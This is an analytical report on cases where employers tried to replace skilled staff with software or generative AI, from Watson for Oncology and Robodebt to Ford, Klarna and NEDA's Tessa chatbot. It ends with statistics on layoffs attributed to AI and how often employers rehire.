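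Agreement is a poor measure of whether a machine could replace the specialists. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) counted Watson as agreeing even if it listed the team's choice only "for consideration", which raises the agreement rates. Agreement also leaves accuracy very uncertain. Suppose each patient has one best treatment, the specialists choose it in 85 per cent of cases, and Watson agrees with them in 80 per cent. Watson could then be right in as few as 65 per cent of cases, if the specialists were right whenever the two differed, or as many as 95 per cent, if Watson chose the best treatment every time the specialists didn't.

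In 2018 the medical news site STAT published details of internal IBM slides that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" from Watson. KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* reports that the slides largely attributed the errors to training on a small number of invented patients. IBM told Fortune (2018) that this was not an accurate or timely account of the product. STAT found no deaths from the bad advice, perhaps because oncologists still made the decisions. In 2022 IBM agreed to sell most of its health data business to an investment firm.

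### Sedasys, a machine for sedating patients

Patients having a colonoscopy often receive propofol, a fast-acting sedative that can stop breathing if the dose is too high. In the United States, an anaesthesiologist or a specially trained nurse usually gives it. Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine was meant to let the doctor doing the colonoscopy sedate the patient without either. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* put the potential American market at 15 million procedures.

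The company first needed FDA approval. The FDA gave the machine an expedited review in April 2008, and a panel of outside experts recommended approval in May 2009 (the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2013). The panel wanted three people in the room whenever doctors used the machine (The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*). The FDA then rejected the machine and approved it only in May 2013, after an appeal.

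Anaesthesiologists opposed Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anaesthesia device throughout. Their professional society argued that the company had too little safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness (Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*). Anaesthesiologists had income to protect, but the FDA, which did not, also hesitated for years.

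The approval covered only light to moderate sedation of healthy patients during routine procedures. Anaesthesiologists typically use propofol for deep sedation, so Sedasys offered lighter sedation than many doctors and patients were used to. The limits also reduced the savings. If one patient in ten is too ill for the machine, a clinic that cannot book all such patients on the same day may still have to pay for an anaesthesiologist every day. And where insurers pay the anaesthesiologist separately, the clinic pays for the machine but the insurer keeps the saving.

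Sales were poor, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 as part of a wider restructuring of its device business. Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* mentions tremendous resistance from anaesthesiologists but no injuries to patients. The company did not publish the project's cost. It seems to have judged the machine's abilities correctly but overestimated how many clinics would buy it.

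### San José State University's online courses

In January 2013 San José State, a public university in California, began offering for-credit courses in remedial maths, college algebra and statistics with Udacity, a Silicon Valley company that made online courses for very large audiences. University leaders hoped to reach students who struggled with introductory material or could not get a place in a class. The president, Mohammad Qayoumi, expected some trouble and said that if the courses did not work the first time, "we'll figure out what went wrong and do better" (*Colleges Adapt Online Courses to Ease Burden*).

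University lecturers still prepared the courses and answered emails, but the university removed their regular contact with a class. Students watched videos, did problems online and could ask Udacity's support staff for help by chat.

Firmin, Schiorring and colleagues (2013), in *SJSU+ Augmented Online Learning Environment Pilot Project*, found that only 33 per cent of the students who finished passed with a C or better. That figure is unfair to the courses, because a fifth of those students came from a high school in a poor area, and many of them had no computer at home. The university's own students allow a better comparison:

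| Course | Passed online, spring 2013 | Passed in a classroom |
|---|---|---|
| Remedial maths | 30% of 47 students | 34% to 54% (students repeating the course, 2004 to 2009) |
| College algebra | 50% of 16 students | 76% (spring 2013) |
| Statistics | 54% of 35 students | 75% (spring 2013) |

All the university's students in the online remedial course had failed it before, so the table compares them with others who were repeating it. With so few students, chance alone could explain the gap between 30 and 34 per cent. Chance is a less likely explanation for the shortfall in the statistics course, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the online pass rate runs from about 38 to 71 per cent.

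The students who failed had mostly stopped working. Of the 107 who submitted the most problem sets, 60 passed, compared with 11 of the other 106. Hard-working students might have passed in any format, but the courses also made it easy to fall behind. Students had to use two websites, and one reported learning by email, nine hours before an exam, that they should have registered 72 hours in advance. Many did not know that they could get help. Early on, about half of the text support staff typed went to five students. A lecturer in front of a class can see who is lost and remind everyone of a deadline, but these parts of the job are easy to overlook when it is described as explaining algebra.

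The university suspended the project in July 2013, while a second round of courses was still running. In that summer round, 83 per cent passed statistics, up from 50.5 per cent in the spring, and 72.6 per cent passed algebra, up from 25.4 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pass rates up for online classes at San Jose State* (2013). But the share of students who stayed to the end fell from 83 to 60 per cent, partly because the university had made it easier to drop out (Campus Technology's *SJSU MOOC Study Reveals Achievement Gains but Low Retention Rates* (2013)). If those overall retention rates applied to each course, the share of all starting students who passed rose from about 42 to 50 per cent in statistics and from 21 to 44 per cent in algebra, though the summer students may have been better prepared.

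Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues later compared the Udacity courses in statistics and psychology with classroom teaching and with online courses that the university had redesigned. Students passed the redesigned courses about as often as classroom ones. The spring courses therefore probably failed because of how the university and Udacity had set them up, not because they were online. The students who failed were harmed most, while Udacity gave up on this market and turned to job training.

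### Robodebt

Australia pays benefits according to what a person earns each fortnight. When tax records showed a higher income than someone had reported, government staff used to investigate, for example by asking employers for pay records. In 2015 the Department of Human Services proposed automating this work to recover more overpayments. The scheme, known as Robodebt, covered payments going back to 2010 and relied heavily on income averaging (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)).

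Averaging spreads a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stops work and claims a benefit for the second half. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the income is A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, the student appears to have received A$175 too much each fortnight. After 13 fortnights on the benefit, the student would receive a demand under the scheme for A$2,275 despite owing nothing.

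An expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry said in The Conversation that this method was completely flawed, because many people on benefits do not have steady earnings. The software worked as officials had specified. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes it as a rigid set of business rules, with none of the learning or judgement that people associate with AI. A clerk applying the same rules with a calculator would have produced the same false debts. The investigators had been useful mainly because they found out when people had earned their money, a task the scheme left to recipients.

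Averaging was also unlawful. The Law Society Journal reports that officials in another department warned in January and February 2015 that the law would have to change. The Cabinet proposal did not explain that the scheme would calculate debts by averaging, and the inquiry found the proposal misleading. Some of the ministers who approved the scheme may therefore not have known about the averaging. Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on it, yet the scheme continued until November 2019 (Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*).

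By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 of them, and in 2020 it agreed to a settlement of A$1.2 billion (The New Daily (2023)). The settlement overlaps with the amount collected because it consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. Mothers told the inquiry about children who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In its final report in 2023, the inquiry called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal".

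### Zillow's home-buying business

Private companies can also rely too heavily on an algorithm's accuracy. The American property website Zillow had long published automated estimates of house values. In 2018 it began buying houses, using algorithms for much of the pricing that estate agents and valuers normally do. In November 2021 it closed the house-buying business, wrote off more than $300 million on houses it had overpaid for, and announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected.

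Predicting a house's price in six months is harder than estimating its value today. Errors that are harmless in an estimate also become losses when a company uses the estimate to buy houses. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5 per cent too high and half are 5 per cent too low. If owners know what their houses are worth and accept only the high offers, the company overpays by 5 per cent on every house it buys, although its estimates are right on average. Zillow's competitor Opendoor also used algorithms to buy houses and stayed in business, so the approach did not always fail.

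### Where machines did replace skilled staff

Until the 1980s most large airliners carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines, fuel, electricity and cabin pressure. Boeing designed its 767 so that computers did much of this work and warned the pilots when something needed attention. Pilots' unions argued that a crew of two would be less safe. A task force appointed by the American president concluded in 1981 that two pilots were enough. Boeing removed the flight engineer's position from its largest aircraft with the 747-400, which entered service in 1989. Airlines usually kept engineers on their older aircraft until they retired the planes, and today almost no passenger airliner carries one.

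Boeing redesigned the aircraft so that much of the flight engineer's work disappeared, and the pilots took over the rest. Airlines had good evidence that this was safe, because they had flown smaller jets with two pilots since the 1960s.

Mortgage underwriters, who judge whether a borrower is likely to repay, lost much of their work to software in the 1990s. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from American lenders, introduced programs that could assess an application in minutes. Freddie Mac's researchers reported in 2002 that its program predicted defaults more accurately than underwriters did and approved more applicants. They were judging their employer's product, but they could check its predictions against whether borrowers later defaulted. Underwriters still handled the applications the software did not approve. But the software could not verify the income on a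 form, which mattered greatly in the 2000s, when many lenders stopped checking incomes.

### What separated the successes from the failures

The quality of the technology explains only some of the results:

| Case | How well the technology did its task | Main other problems |
|---|---|---|
| Indiana | Poorly; lost documents and technical faults | Loss of caseworkers' help, weak contract performance |
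| MD Anderson | Unknown | Incompatible records, poor control of spending |
| Watson for Oncology | Unevenly | Advice that did not suit other countries |
| Sedasys | Well enough for a narrow approval | Small savings, professional resistance, weak sales |
| San José State | Poorly at first, better by summer | Unprepared students, confusing instructions |
| Robodebt | As instructed | An inaccurate and unlawful rule |

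Watson for Oncology is the clearest example of people overestimating a machine's ability. Indiana's officials misjudged what caseworkers did, counting the forms they processed but overlooking the help they gave. The manufacturer of Sedasys overestimated customer demand. In the Robodebt case, the evidence that officials ignored the law is clearer than the evidence that they were too impressed by computers.

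Who paid for mistakes also mattered. When XCON left a cable out of an order, DEC had to supply it free, and when mortgage software approved a bad loan, Freddie Mac could lose money, so both companies had good reason to find errors. In Indiana and Australia, people on benefits paid. Every wrongful refusal or false debt looked like a saving in the government's accounts, so a manager who judged either scheme by its budget would have thought it was going well.

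The successful employers also found out whether the machine worked before they depended on it. An airline that doubted the two-pilot 767 could keep flying its older aircraft with flight engineers. Indiana started small, with 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, but it added 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 in May, even though documents had been piling up since the first winter. It had also begun moving its staff to IBM seven months before the first county switched over, so it could not easily go back to the old system.

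Professionals' objections are not always a reliable guide. Pilots said that removing the flight engineer was dangerous, and they were wrong. Anaesthesiologists may have been partly right about Sedasys, and the Australian officials who warned about the law were completely right. The warnings that proved correct were often specific enough to check. For example, a lawyer could have determined in 2015 whether averaging was legal, and the advice would have cost much less than the A$1.2 billion settlement.

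### Why a list of failures cannot give a failure rate

Five of the cases in this section are famous because they failed. Failures lead to lawsuits, audits and inquiries, which produce documents. When a replacement succeeds, people soon stop thinking of it as a replacement. For example, few passengers notice that their aircraft has no flight engineer.

Suppose that organisations try 1,000 replacements, of which 800 succeed and 200 fail. If investigators or journalists write up half of the failures but only one success in 50, readers will find 100 failures and 16 successes. They might conclude that 86 per cent of replacements fail, when the true figure is 20 per cent. In general:

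*share of failures among known cases = f × a ÷ (f × a + (1 − f) × b)*

Here *f* is the true failure rate, *a* is the chance that a failure becomes known, and *b* is the chance that a success becomes known. Nobody knows *a* or *b*, so we can't work out *f* from even a long list of failures.

Indiana's case alone would be misleading, because every American state came to use some form of remote casework. Wu and Meyer note that in 2002 only ten states had online applications, call centres or telephone interviews for food assistance. By 2016 every state had at least one of these. Adoption does not prove success, however. Texas cancelled a contract similar to Indiana's with the consultancy Accenture in 2007, after the new system had wrongly ended thousands of children's health insurance. Florida did reduce its welfare staff, but some of the work moved to thousands of community organisations, which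 the state asked to help people apply and which had little money or training for this.

The record can also be biased toward successes, because private companies can keep their failures quiet more easily than governments can, and vendors publish their successes. IBM's announcements alone would have given a reader too high an opinion of Watson for Oncology. Public agencies are therefore probably overrepresented among known failures, and technology companies' customers among known successes.

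To estimate how often replacement fails, researchers would have to choose projects before anyone knew the results, for example by following every automation contract that a state signed in a given year. They would also have to decide when to judge each project, because the result can change with the date. San José State's courses looked like a clear failure in July 2013, but by the end of August it was much harder to say whether they had failed.

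## Attempts to replace skilled staff with generative AI

Since late 2022, employers have been able to use language models for work that older software could not do, such as answering an unusual complaint or writing an article. Few attempts to replace staff with these models have led to a court case or public inquiry, so most of the evidence comes from journalists and the employers themselves. We know less about these attempts than about Robodebt or Indiana's welfare offices, and some of the most repeated claims are unconfirmed.

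### Ford's veteran engineers

In June 2026 Ford announced that it had put about 350 experienced engineers to work on quality because its automated systems had not produced good enough cars. Charles Poon, Ford's head of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had "mistakenly" thought it could get a high-quality product by introducing AI and giving it the design requirements. Many outlets reported that Ford had replaced engineers with AI and then hired them back, but Ford's statements support only part of that account.

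The hiring took three years, so it began in about mid-2023. According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, many of the 350 were former employees and others came from suppliers. Carscoops adds that Ford also recruited from other carmakers and promoted people from within, so some of the 350 already worked there. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* gives a lower figure of about 300, possibly because it covers only the vehicle engineering division.

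It is unclear how many of the 350 engineers, if any, Ford had earlier dismissed. The FOX 2 Detroit headline *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (2026) implies that they had lost their jobs because of AI, and CBT News writes that Ford "let go of" its experienced engineers. But in Fox Business' account, Poon said only that many veterans left before Ford could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) notes that he was vague about why they left. Some may have retired or moved to a supplier. Ford cut about 3,000 white-collar jobs in August 2022, but *Ford is cutting 3,000 jobs in bid to lower costs* (Krisher, 2022) attributes those cuts to lowering costs and the switch to electric vehicles.

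The dates also make it doubtful that generative AI was the main problem. If Ford began bringing in veterans in mid-2023, its reliance on automation must have started earlier, when ChatGPT was at most a few months old. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, spoke of "automated quality systems", which could include much older software. The case is therefore better evidence of what experienced engineers know than of what 2026 models can do.

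Design requirements leave out much of what veteran engineers know. For example, a requirement might state how much pressure a hose connector must withstand. A veteran might remember that a similar connector kept coming loose because assembly workers could not see whether it had clicked into place. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the veterans now run weekly design reviews and reprogram the AI tools. Ford still uses AI for narrower inspections. In 33 plants, more than 1,000 cameras check details such as hose and electrical connections and alert a worker when something looks wrong.

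Between 2025 and 2026, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in the research firm JD Power's survey of new cars. The survey covers only the first three months of ownership, and Ford is still the most recalled carmaker in the United States. Galhotra said that Ford's software, hardware and manufacturing teams had often worked in isolation. The company changed more than its staffing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the veterans. However, they would only have to reduce recall costs slightly to pay for themselves. If each costs $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million, or about 1.5 per cent of the $4.8 billion a year that recalls were costing Ford by mid-2024.

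### Klarna's customer service

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, used AI for customer service, which is less expert work. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats* reports that Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents and customers were as satisfied as before. Klarna also said customers solved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent.

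These figures suggest most conversations were simple. If an agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents have about 6.7 million minutes between them, or 2.9 minutes for each conversation. An agent can answer a question about a refund date in three minutes, but probably can't resolve a case of fraud in that time.

In 2025 Klarna began recruiting human agents again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had admitted to Bloomberg News that the company went too far in relying on the chatbot to cut costs (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants*). He said that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a person. The new recruitment started as a small pilot, and Klarna kept the assistant. The company later estimated that its technology does the work of 853 people, up from an original estimate of 700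 (Customer Service Manager, *Klarna Credits AI for Halving Workforce While Boosting Staff Pay*). Klarna therefore made it easier for customers to reach a person, but did not return most of the assistant's work to human agents.

Klarna's total headcount also kept falling, from 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 about three years later, mostly because the company did not replace people who left. City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter* puts the reduction at 50 per cent by early 2026. *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* (Munis, 2026) starts from more than 7,000 in 2022, a figure that probably dates from before May of that year, when Klarna announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff. ChatGPT did not come out until November, so a count that starts from 7,000 includes cuts that AI can't explain.

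Klarna outsources its customer service (Fortune, 2024), so many of the agents whose work the assistant took over were never on its payroll. The halving of Klarna's own staff must therefore have come largely from other jobs, and Klarna has published much less about how AI does those.

Siemiatkowski expects the company to shrink from about 3,000 people to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 per cent leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of those who left, it would have only about 1,230 people after four years. Even his forecast therefore implies that Klarna will fill about half of its vacancies. He has said AI can do every job, including his own, but he also told an interviewer that Klarna will still need people to manage relationships with large retailers.

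The smaller workforce has not visibly hurt the business. Klarna (2026) reports that revenue rose 104 per cent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, while operating expenses fell 8 per cent. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports 120 million active customers, 8 per cent more than a year earlier, and a profit of $9 million after a loss of $53 million. The profit is weak evidence about staffing because revenue in that quarter included a $69 million gain from selling loans. These figures also don't measure how well Klarna handles a disputed payment.

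### Commonwealth Bank's withdrawn job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying an AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the bank was in fact offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The staff's union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal and said calls were rising. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and admitted its assessment had been flawed.

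The bank's figures did not justify the cuts even if the bot worked as well as the bank claimed. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls take about 333 hours, or about nine full-time jobs at 38 hours a week. Handling 2,000 fewer calls would free 45 people only if each call lasted about 51 minutes. The bot may also have taken over other duties from the 45 employees, but the bank did not give that as its reason.

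This was a small decision for a bank with tens of thousands of employees, and we know about it mainly because a union contested it. Lucy Beaumont of SHL, which makes employment tests, told Bussewitz that employers do not always announce such reversals.

### A helpline for people with eating disorders

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, ran a helpline with about six paid staff and up to 200 trained volunteers. Nearly 70,000 people contacted the helpline in a year. In March 2023 NEDA told the staff, who had just formed a union, that it would close the helpline. It planned to direct people to other resources, including a chatbot called Tessa. NEDA said Tessa was not a replacement for the helpline, but the chatbot would be one of the few services left for someone looking for help on its website.

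NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May, two days before the helpline was due to close. Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, had published screenshots in which the chatbot advised her to count calories, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer a day and lose one to two pounds a week. Such advice is common in diet books but can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder.

NEDA had some good evidence for the original Tessa. Researchers had tested it in a randomised trial of about 700 women at risk of an eating disorder and found that it modestly reduced their worries about weight and body shape. But that version could only give answers that experts had written in advance. The company that ran it later added generative AI, and NEDA said it had not known about the change. The trial therefore provided no evidence about the version that gave Maxwell diet advice. The researchers had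 also designed Tessa to deliver a prevention course, not to talk to people in a crisis.

NEDA's chief executive said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa before anyone noticed such advice. Even if 2,500 conversations with the same version had produced no harmful answers, NEDA could have concluded only that the rate was probably below 0.12 per cent. Among 70,000 people a year, that could still mean 84 harmful answers. After removing Tessa, NEDA did not reopen the helpline and referred people to other charities.

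### Reviewing government contracts

In early 2025 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no background in health care, wrote an AI program to decide which contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals for former soldiers, and deciding whether a hospital needs a contract usually takes people who know medicine, procurement and the hospital itself.

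ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the program and published its findings in June 2025. The program gave an older OpenAI model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and prompted it to judge whether the department could do without the contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. ProPublica found that the department had since cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing machine used in cancer research.

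Lavingia told ProPublica that he would not recommend acting on the program's output without checking it, and the department said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, so we can't tell how many contracts the department cancelled because of the AI. The program still clearly could not do the expert's task.

A better model would correct only some of the program's faults. The models of late 2026 can read a whole contract and are much less likely to invent its value. But the program also used its model to judge whether the department's own staff could do the work, and no model could do that reliably from the contract alone, without information about who the staff were or how busy they were.

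### Two experiments in journalism

Between November 2022 and January 2023, the technology site CNET published 77 articles, mostly about personal finance, that an AI tool had drafted. After readers and other journalists found mistakes, CNET reviewed all the articles and corrected 41. Some corrections were minor, but one article gave the first year's earnings on $10,000 in a savings account at 3 per cent interest as $10,300 instead of $300. CNET paused the project.

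CNET's editors had reviewed the drafts before publication. They could have found the interest error in seconds by checking the calculation, but an editor has little reason to do that when a draft reads well. If CNET planned on quick reviews, it overestimated its savings, because checking every figure takes much longer than reading a draft.

In October 2024 the Polish public radio station Off Radio Kraków relaunched with three AI presenters, having ended its work with about a dozen journalists. Its head, Marcin Pulit, said their work had ended for financial reasons, not because of AI. The station broadcast an invented interview with the poet Wisława Szymborska, who had died in 2012, and one of the journalists gathered thousands of signatures against the presenters. The experiment was planned to last up to three months, but the station stopped it after about a week. The technology produced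 the broadcasts as intended, but many people objected to a public broadcaster using it this way.

### Replacements that have lasted

IBM has automated much of its human resources work. The company says its AskHR system answers 94 per cent of employees' questions without involving a person. In May 2025 the chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told The Wall Street Journal that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred human resources staff. He added that IBM's total employment had risen because the company hired more programmers and salespeople.

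In February 2026 IBM announced that it would triple entry-level hiring in the United States, including for jobs that people say AI can do. Illingworth describes this as a reversal like those at Ford and Commonwealth Bank, but IBM kept its AskHR chatbot and changed the junior jobs. New personnel staff step in when the chatbot can't help, correct its answers and talk to managers. If those duties take less time than answering every question did, IBM has saved labour on one task and used some of it for others.

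The questions left for people are probably harder than average, so a 94 per cent success rate does not mean that 94 per cent of the work is gone. If a hard question takes five times as long as an easy one, then 94 easy questions and 6 hard ones take 124 units of time, of which the hard ones take 30. People would still have 24 per cent of the work, rather than 6 per cent.

In May 2023 Krishna said that AI and other automation could replace 30 per cent of IBM's roughly 26,000 back-office jobs, or about 7,800, within five years. Two years later he confirmed that AI had replaced a couple of hundred jobs in human resources, less than 3 per cent of the 7,800. The number across all back-office jobs may be much higher. The forecast could still come true by 2028 if newer models speed up the change, but the slow start suggests that he was too optimistic about timing.

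Duolingo, an American company that makes a language-learning app, stopped working with about 10 per cent of its contractors around the end of 2023. Many had written or translated lessons, and the company confirmed that AI was part of the reason for the cut. In April 2025 it released 148 new courses, which it said had taken about a year to make, compared with 12 years for its first 100. Revenue rose from $531 million in 2023 to $748 million in 2024, and daily users grew by about half.

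Some users complained about the quality of AI-written lessons, and many more objected in 2025 when the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, announced that Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. The company still gained users that year, but user growth doesn't measure how much people learn. Many of the new courses were existing beginners' courses adapted for speakers of other languages, which is easier than designing a course from scratch. Duolingo could also check lessons before releasing them and correct mistakes afterwards at little cost.

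Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said in September 2025 that AI agents had allowed a much larger cut there, from 9,000 customer support staff to about 5,000, and that the company had moved some of the affected staff to other jobs. Salesforce sells the same kind of AI agents to other companies, so it has a strong reason to present the change as a success.

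In these examples and at iKang, the Chinese health-check company that cut its radiologists by 60 per cent, the work came in large numbers of similar cases, and people remained available for the difficult ones. The employers also continued to grow or had steady work, so they could reduce staff gradually or move them to other jobs. However, much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and a slow decline in quality might not show in their accounts for years.

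### What Block's results can show

In February 2026, Block announced 4,000 job cuts, which would reduce its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Jack Dorsey attributed the cuts to AI tools and said that the business was strong. Block's gross profit rose 17 per cent in 2025 to about $10.4 billion, and the company forecast about $12.2 billion for 2026. If it meets that forecast with 6,000 people, its gross profit per employee will roughly double.

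That would be impressive, but it would not show that AI had replaced the 4,000 employees. Much of Block's income comes from fees on payments and loans, which its existing software continues to collect after the people who wrote it have left. By Elon Musk's account, Twitter went from nearly 8,000 employees to about 1,500 within six months of his takeover in October 2022. That was a deeper cut than Block's, and Twitter did not claim that AI would do the work. The site had more faults and lost advertisers, but it kept running.

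To find out whether AI took over the work at Block, researchers would need to know what the 4,000 people did and who or what does it now. They could compare, before and after the cut, how quickly the company releases new products, how often its systems fail and how long customers wait for help. Some problems could take longer than a year to appear. If the only two engineers who understood a rarely used system both left, Block may not notice until that system breaks.

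### Which assumptions failed

The table sorts the cases by the assumption that seems to have failed. It leaves out iKang and Salesforce, whose results come almost entirely from the companies' own figures.

| Case | What seems to have failed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | Capability: tools lacked veterans' knowledge | Whether Ford dismissed anyone because of AI |
| Klarna | Capability: lower quality in some conversations | How quality changed and how many agents returned |
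| Commonwealth Bank | Demand: more calls than the bank allowed for | How many calls the bot really handled |
| NEDA | Capability: dangerous advice | How many people received it |
| Veterans Affairs | Capability, and scope: no knowledge of the department's staff | How far officials relied on the program |
| CNET | Capability, and cost: proper checking took more time | Whether the tool would still have saved money |
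| Off Radio Kraków | Public acceptance | Whether listeners would have got used to it |
| IBM | Nothing so far, except perhaps timing | How much work remains for people |
| Duolingo | Nothing visible so far | How well the new courses teach |
| Block | No verdict possible | What AI does in place of those who left |

Capability is the most common problem in the table, but three of those cases, NEDA, Veterans Affairs and CNET, involved models that are now obsolete, and Ford's tools may not have been language models. These cases therefore don't show that the AI of December 2026 would fail at the same tasks. CNET's arithmetic error, for instance, would be very surprising from a current model.

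The most popular explanation is that managers overlook work that is not in anyone's job description. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that employers fail to count work such as building trust within a team. Illingworth similarly argues that Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank counted what the machine produced but not the problems people had been preventing. This is plausible, and the Ford case comes closest to supporting it. But the known mistake at Commonwealth Bank involved phone calls, which are easy to count, and IBM still uses its system. Hidden work may have mattered in these cases, but nobody has measured it.

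Klarna is the hardest to classify because its chief executive admitted a mistake while the company kept shrinking. If human agents now handle only fraud and angry customers, Klarna overestimated AI slightly and corrected the error at little expense. If they also fix many of the AI assistant's mistakes, the error was larger. Klarna could settle this by publishing how many conversations the assistant passes to human agents and how often customers return with the same problem.

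## Layoffs attributed to AI and how many are reversed

Most claims about how often employers cut jobs because of AI, or later hire people to do that work again, rest on counts of announced layoffs and on polls. Individual cases such as Ford and Klarna can't show how common either is. An *AI-attributed layoff* is a job cut that the employer says was due to AI, whether or not AI took over the work. In a *reversal*, an employer hires people to do work it had earlier handed to a machine.

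### Counting the layoffs

The usual source for layoffs attributed to AI is Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that employers pay to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Every month it adds up the job cuts that US employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has counted AI as a separate reason since 2023. According to Forkast, employers attributed 54,836 job cuts to AI in 2025. The table combines overall totals from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, with AI counts from BenefitsPRO's *US job cuts soar 54% to highest level since 2020* (2025), Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, and the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026).

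| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 20.6% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 39.8% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 2.9% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 27.9% |

May and November account for 42 per cent of the AI-attributed cuts in 2026, so a few large announcements probably drive the total. Someone looking only at October would have thought the trend was over. In November, the employers blaming AI included technology companies, insurers and consumer goods makers, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

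The count covers planned job cuts, some of which will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030. Nobody checks whether AI takes over the work, and the count does not separate experts from other staff.

The count also leaves out jobs that disappear without an announcement, such as vacancies that a company never fills. Economists at Goldman Sachs, who keep a similar tally, found 208,000 AI-attributed layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In June, they used a separate model to estimate that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, Lichtenberg reports.

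Either number is small relative to the American labour market. James and Pendell cite an official figure of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges in March 2026 in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*. At that rate, the 142,393 cuts attributed to AI would be about 0.7 per cent of all layoffs over the same eleven months.

Total announced job cuts fell by 41 per cent in 2026, while those attributed to AI more than doubled. Much of the fall came from government, which had cut heavily in 2025, but cuts outside government fell too. The count can't show whether AI caused more layoffs while other causes led to fewer, or whether employers gave a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

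### Estimates of reversal

Estimates of how many cuts employers reverse range from about one in 20 to more than half. The lowest comes from employment records in Visier's *Layoff Boomerangs*. Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026), TechIntelPro's *Orgvue Research* (2026) and Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* describe polls of managers, while SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes SHL's poll of workers. The highest estimates include forecasts from two research firms, Forrester (*Predictions 2026*) and Gartner (two announcements in 2026).

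| Sponsor and what it sells | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Visier: software for analysing staff data | Records of 2.4 million employees at 142 large organisations | Employers rehired 5.3% of the people they had laid off |
| Orgvue: workforce-planning software | 300 American personnel managers, September 2025 | 32% of organisations that cut staff to save money with AI had rehired |
| Robert Half: recruitment | 1,365 Canadian hiring managers | 34% of employers that cut jobs during early AI adoption had reinstated the same or similar ones |
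| Careerminds: help for dismissed staff | 600 personnel managers who had made layoffs in the past year, February 2026 | 33% had refilled a quarter to a half of the roles, and 36% more than half |
| SHL: tests of job skills | 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, June and July 2026 | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons said AI had replaced them and their employer had asked them back |
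| Forrester: research and advice | Forecast, late 2025 | Employers will reverse half of AI-attributed layoffs |
| Gartner: research and advice | Forecast, February 2026 | Half of companies that attributed cuts to AI will rehire by 2027 |
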